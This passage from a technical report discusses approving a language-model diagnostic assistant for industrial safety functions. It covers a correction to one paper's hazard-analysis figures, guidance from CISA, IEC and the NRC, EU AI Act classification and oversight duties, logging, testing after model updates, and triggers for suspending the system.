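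Some of the calculations also need correcting. Siddique states that reviewing a draft does no harm once the AI finds at least 74% of hazards, but the paper's formula gives 84%. The paper also states that people and AI working independently find 88%, but that figure assumes three human analysts, while the 68% assumes one reviewer. With one analyst, the formula for independent work gives 84%. This is less than the analyst finds alone, which is impossible if the team simply merges the two lists.

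The practical advice does not depend on these numbers. Engineers can write their own hazard list first and then ask the model what is missing, just as operators can record a diagnosis before seeing the model's. The assurance case should also record who or what first proposed each hazard, because an assessor cannot tell from the hazard table alone how much independent thought went into it.

### Standards and advice on protective functions

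The clearest official statement on language models in protective functions is non-binding guidance from CISA and its partners. They write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions, they explain, and can invent plausible information. They accept AI recommendations that support an operator's decision, but advise sending data out of the control network to the AI instead of giving the AI permanent access to that network.

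The second edition of the functional-safety standard IEC 61508, published in 2010, predates today's language models. It lists one AI technique for software, the use of AI to correct faults, and marks it "not recommended" at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, addresses AI directly, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements. It divides AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can cover, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known.

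Its successor is ISO/IEC TS 22440. Siddique cites the first part as a 2026 committee draft and objects that its annex on AI-based software tools treats a tool's output as either correct or incorrect. A plausible but incomplete hazard list fits neither category well. Standards like these bind a plant only if a law, permit or contract requires them.

Nuclear operators also have to meet binding regulations. Nuclear Engineering International describes a review of US rules by the Southwest Research Institute for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Most of the regulations do not prescribe how to perform a calculation, so they leave room for AI. The exceptions include the rules on emergency core cooling and fracture toughness, which call for physics-based models. The institute also found potential gaps in 71 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply but are not binding. The largest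 group concerned periodic testing, monitoring and reporting.

Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports that an official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers existing regulations flexible enough for AI but expects more difficulty in verifying that a system is explainable. The NRC continued work on that question with a workshop on regulatory and technical considerations in September 2026. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants in an international exercise on real-time plant monitoring drew up mock safety documentation for an AI system. Regulators can learn from such an exercise what to ask for, but it does not result in an approved product.

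### Diagnostic uses under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, but as of December 2026 its rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them and entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley reports. The new dates, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure
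- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I

A diagnostic system falls under the critical-infrastructure rules only if it is a safety component and serves digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the rules as also requiring the system's user to be an organisation that a member state has designated as a critical entity.

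The Commission counts a system as a safety component if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. This can include detecting dangerous conditions, or worn parts that could directly cause harm if left unmaintained. Systems that only inform people or optimise performance do not count. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) summarises the Commission examples in the first three rows below, and the last two rows apply the same reasoning to the cooling-water assistant.

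| Use | Classification under the draft |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies in data on the stability of a power grid | High-risk |
| Acting as a pressure sensor in a water-pressure monitoring system | High-risk |
| Predicting maintenance of a gas pipeline whose safety systems work independently | Not high-risk |
| Advising on a pump at a designated heating supplier, with an independent low-flow trip | Probably not high-risk |
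| Advising on a pump at a chemical plant | Outside this category, because chemical production is not listed |

The heating supplier's position could change if it stopped inspecting pumps and relied on the assistant to find dangerous wear. The Commission wants assessors to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, and the supplier would have removed one by ending its inspections.

A system described as "advisory" may still count as high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare for a human assessment, but the Commission says this exemption doesn't cover systems that give a specific recommendation, such as "Switch to the standby pump." In *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte also reads the guidelines more broadly. It argues that a system can be a safety component because its failure would endanger people, even if nobody intended it to protect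 them. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's closed list of safety functions for critical infrastructure, so a supplier near the boundary should get legal advice.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) were still a draft when consultation closed in June 2026, and no final version appears to have followed. According to the draft, even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

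Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must enable the people overseeing a system "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Article calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, not to prevent it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign competent people to oversee it. Workload and staffing also contribute to automation bias, but the provider controls neither.

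Laux and Ruschemeier expect the duty to be hard to enforce, partly because proving over-reliance requires knowing what an unbiased person would have decided. Operator trials that include a group given no advice could supply some of that evidence. Official standards are of little help so far, since by October 2026 the EU had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

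### Logs that allow reconstruction

After approval, the plant needs to be able to reconstruct any diagnosis that someone questions. CISA recommends logging time stamps, inputs and outputs, and giving the AI its own identity in the log so that nobody confuses its actions with a person's. For a language model, "inputs" should mean the complete prompt, including retrieved passages and computed summaries. The log should also include the model and prompt versions, what the operator's screen displayed, what the operator did, and the cause once it is confirmed.

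Saving only the inputs and planning to rerun the model later is risky because the answer may vary between runs, and the provider may have retired that version of the model by the time an investigation starts.

### Reviewing accepted advice as well as rejected advice

Errors in the diagnoses that operators accept can be more serious than errors in those they reject, because people act on accepted diagnoses. Suppose operators accept 170 of 200 diagnoses in a quarter and reject 30. If 12 of the accepted and 15 of the rejected diagnoses were wrong, a review of rejections alone would miss 12 of the 27 errors.

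A plant can check a random sample of accepted diagnoses against an inspection or an independent measurement, not just the repair record. In the example, operators also rejected 15 correct diagnoses, perhaps because the screen presented them badly or because earlier errors had reduced operators' trust in the model. If the acceptance rate rises while accuracy stays the same, operators may be checking less.

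### How an update invalidates earlier tests

A new model version can have the same overall accuracy as the old one and still be less safe. Suppose the old version got 144 of 150 fixed test cases right and missed six cases of mild impeller wear. The new version also gets 144 right, but misses six exchanger leaks. Any claim in the assurance case that the system detects these leaks is now false, so engineers should compare the versions case by case.

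Settings that engineers tuned to the old version can also stop working after an update. If the new version outputs 90% confidence for almost every diagnosis, an abstention threshold of 80% no longer screens out the doubtful ones. The new version may also accept more of a specialist model's errors, or write explanations that operators find more persuasive.

After any change, engineers should rerun the fixed cases several times to allow for ordinary variation. Some changes require more:

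| Change | Further tests before the system returns to use |
|---|---|
| Prompt or retrieved documents | Evidence and citation checks |
| Model version | Accuracy by fault, confidence, and the comparison with existing tools |
| Sensor or summary calculation | Drift and missing-data cases for that input |
| Equipment or operating mode | New cases from the changed plant, and recalibrated confidence |
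| Operator's screen | A new operator trial |

Engineers should adjust prompts on cases outside the fixed set, as in the original tests. The plant can add newly confirmed faults to that set.

A hosted model may change without the plant knowing. Running a small set of fixed cases every day can reveal a large change, but could easily miss one that affects only rare faults. The contract should therefore fix the version and require notice before the provider changes or retires it. CISA also wants vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice, and operators to be able to disable AI features.

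The same guidance recommends regularly updating models with new plant data, which conflicts with keeping a tested version fixed. A plant can reconcile the two by grouping changes into occasional releases. It can run each new release alongside the approved version, without showing operators the new release's answers, until the tests are complete.

An update may also have legal consequences in the EU. McCann FitzGerald explain that the EU's high-risk rules will not apply to most critical-infrastructure systems already in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly. Replacing the language model might be such a change, so the engineer who approves the replacement should ask whether it is before going ahead.

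### Conditions for withdrawal

A plant should decide in advance what will end or suspend the approval, because people who have come to depend on a system may find reasons to keep it running. CISA recommends setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. For the cooling-water assistant, they could include:

- an unannounced model change
- loss of a required sensor
- a missed exchanger leak
- more errors than the approval allowed for.

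The last condition needs a numerical threshold. If the approval was based on a 5% error rate, engineers should expect about three errors in 60 independent, confirmed cases. Seven or more would occur by chance only about 3% of the time at that rate, so seven errors in 60 cases is a reasonable trigger for suspending the system. If engineers repeat the test every month, they should set a stricter trigger, because repeated testing produces more false alarms. They should suspend the system immediately after any missed leak, because gathering statistical proof would require more missed leaks.

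The shift supervisor should be able to suspend the system with one action and without the vendor's help. The operators then return to the written alarm responses, and the engineer responsible for the approval decides which tests the system must pass before they can use it again.
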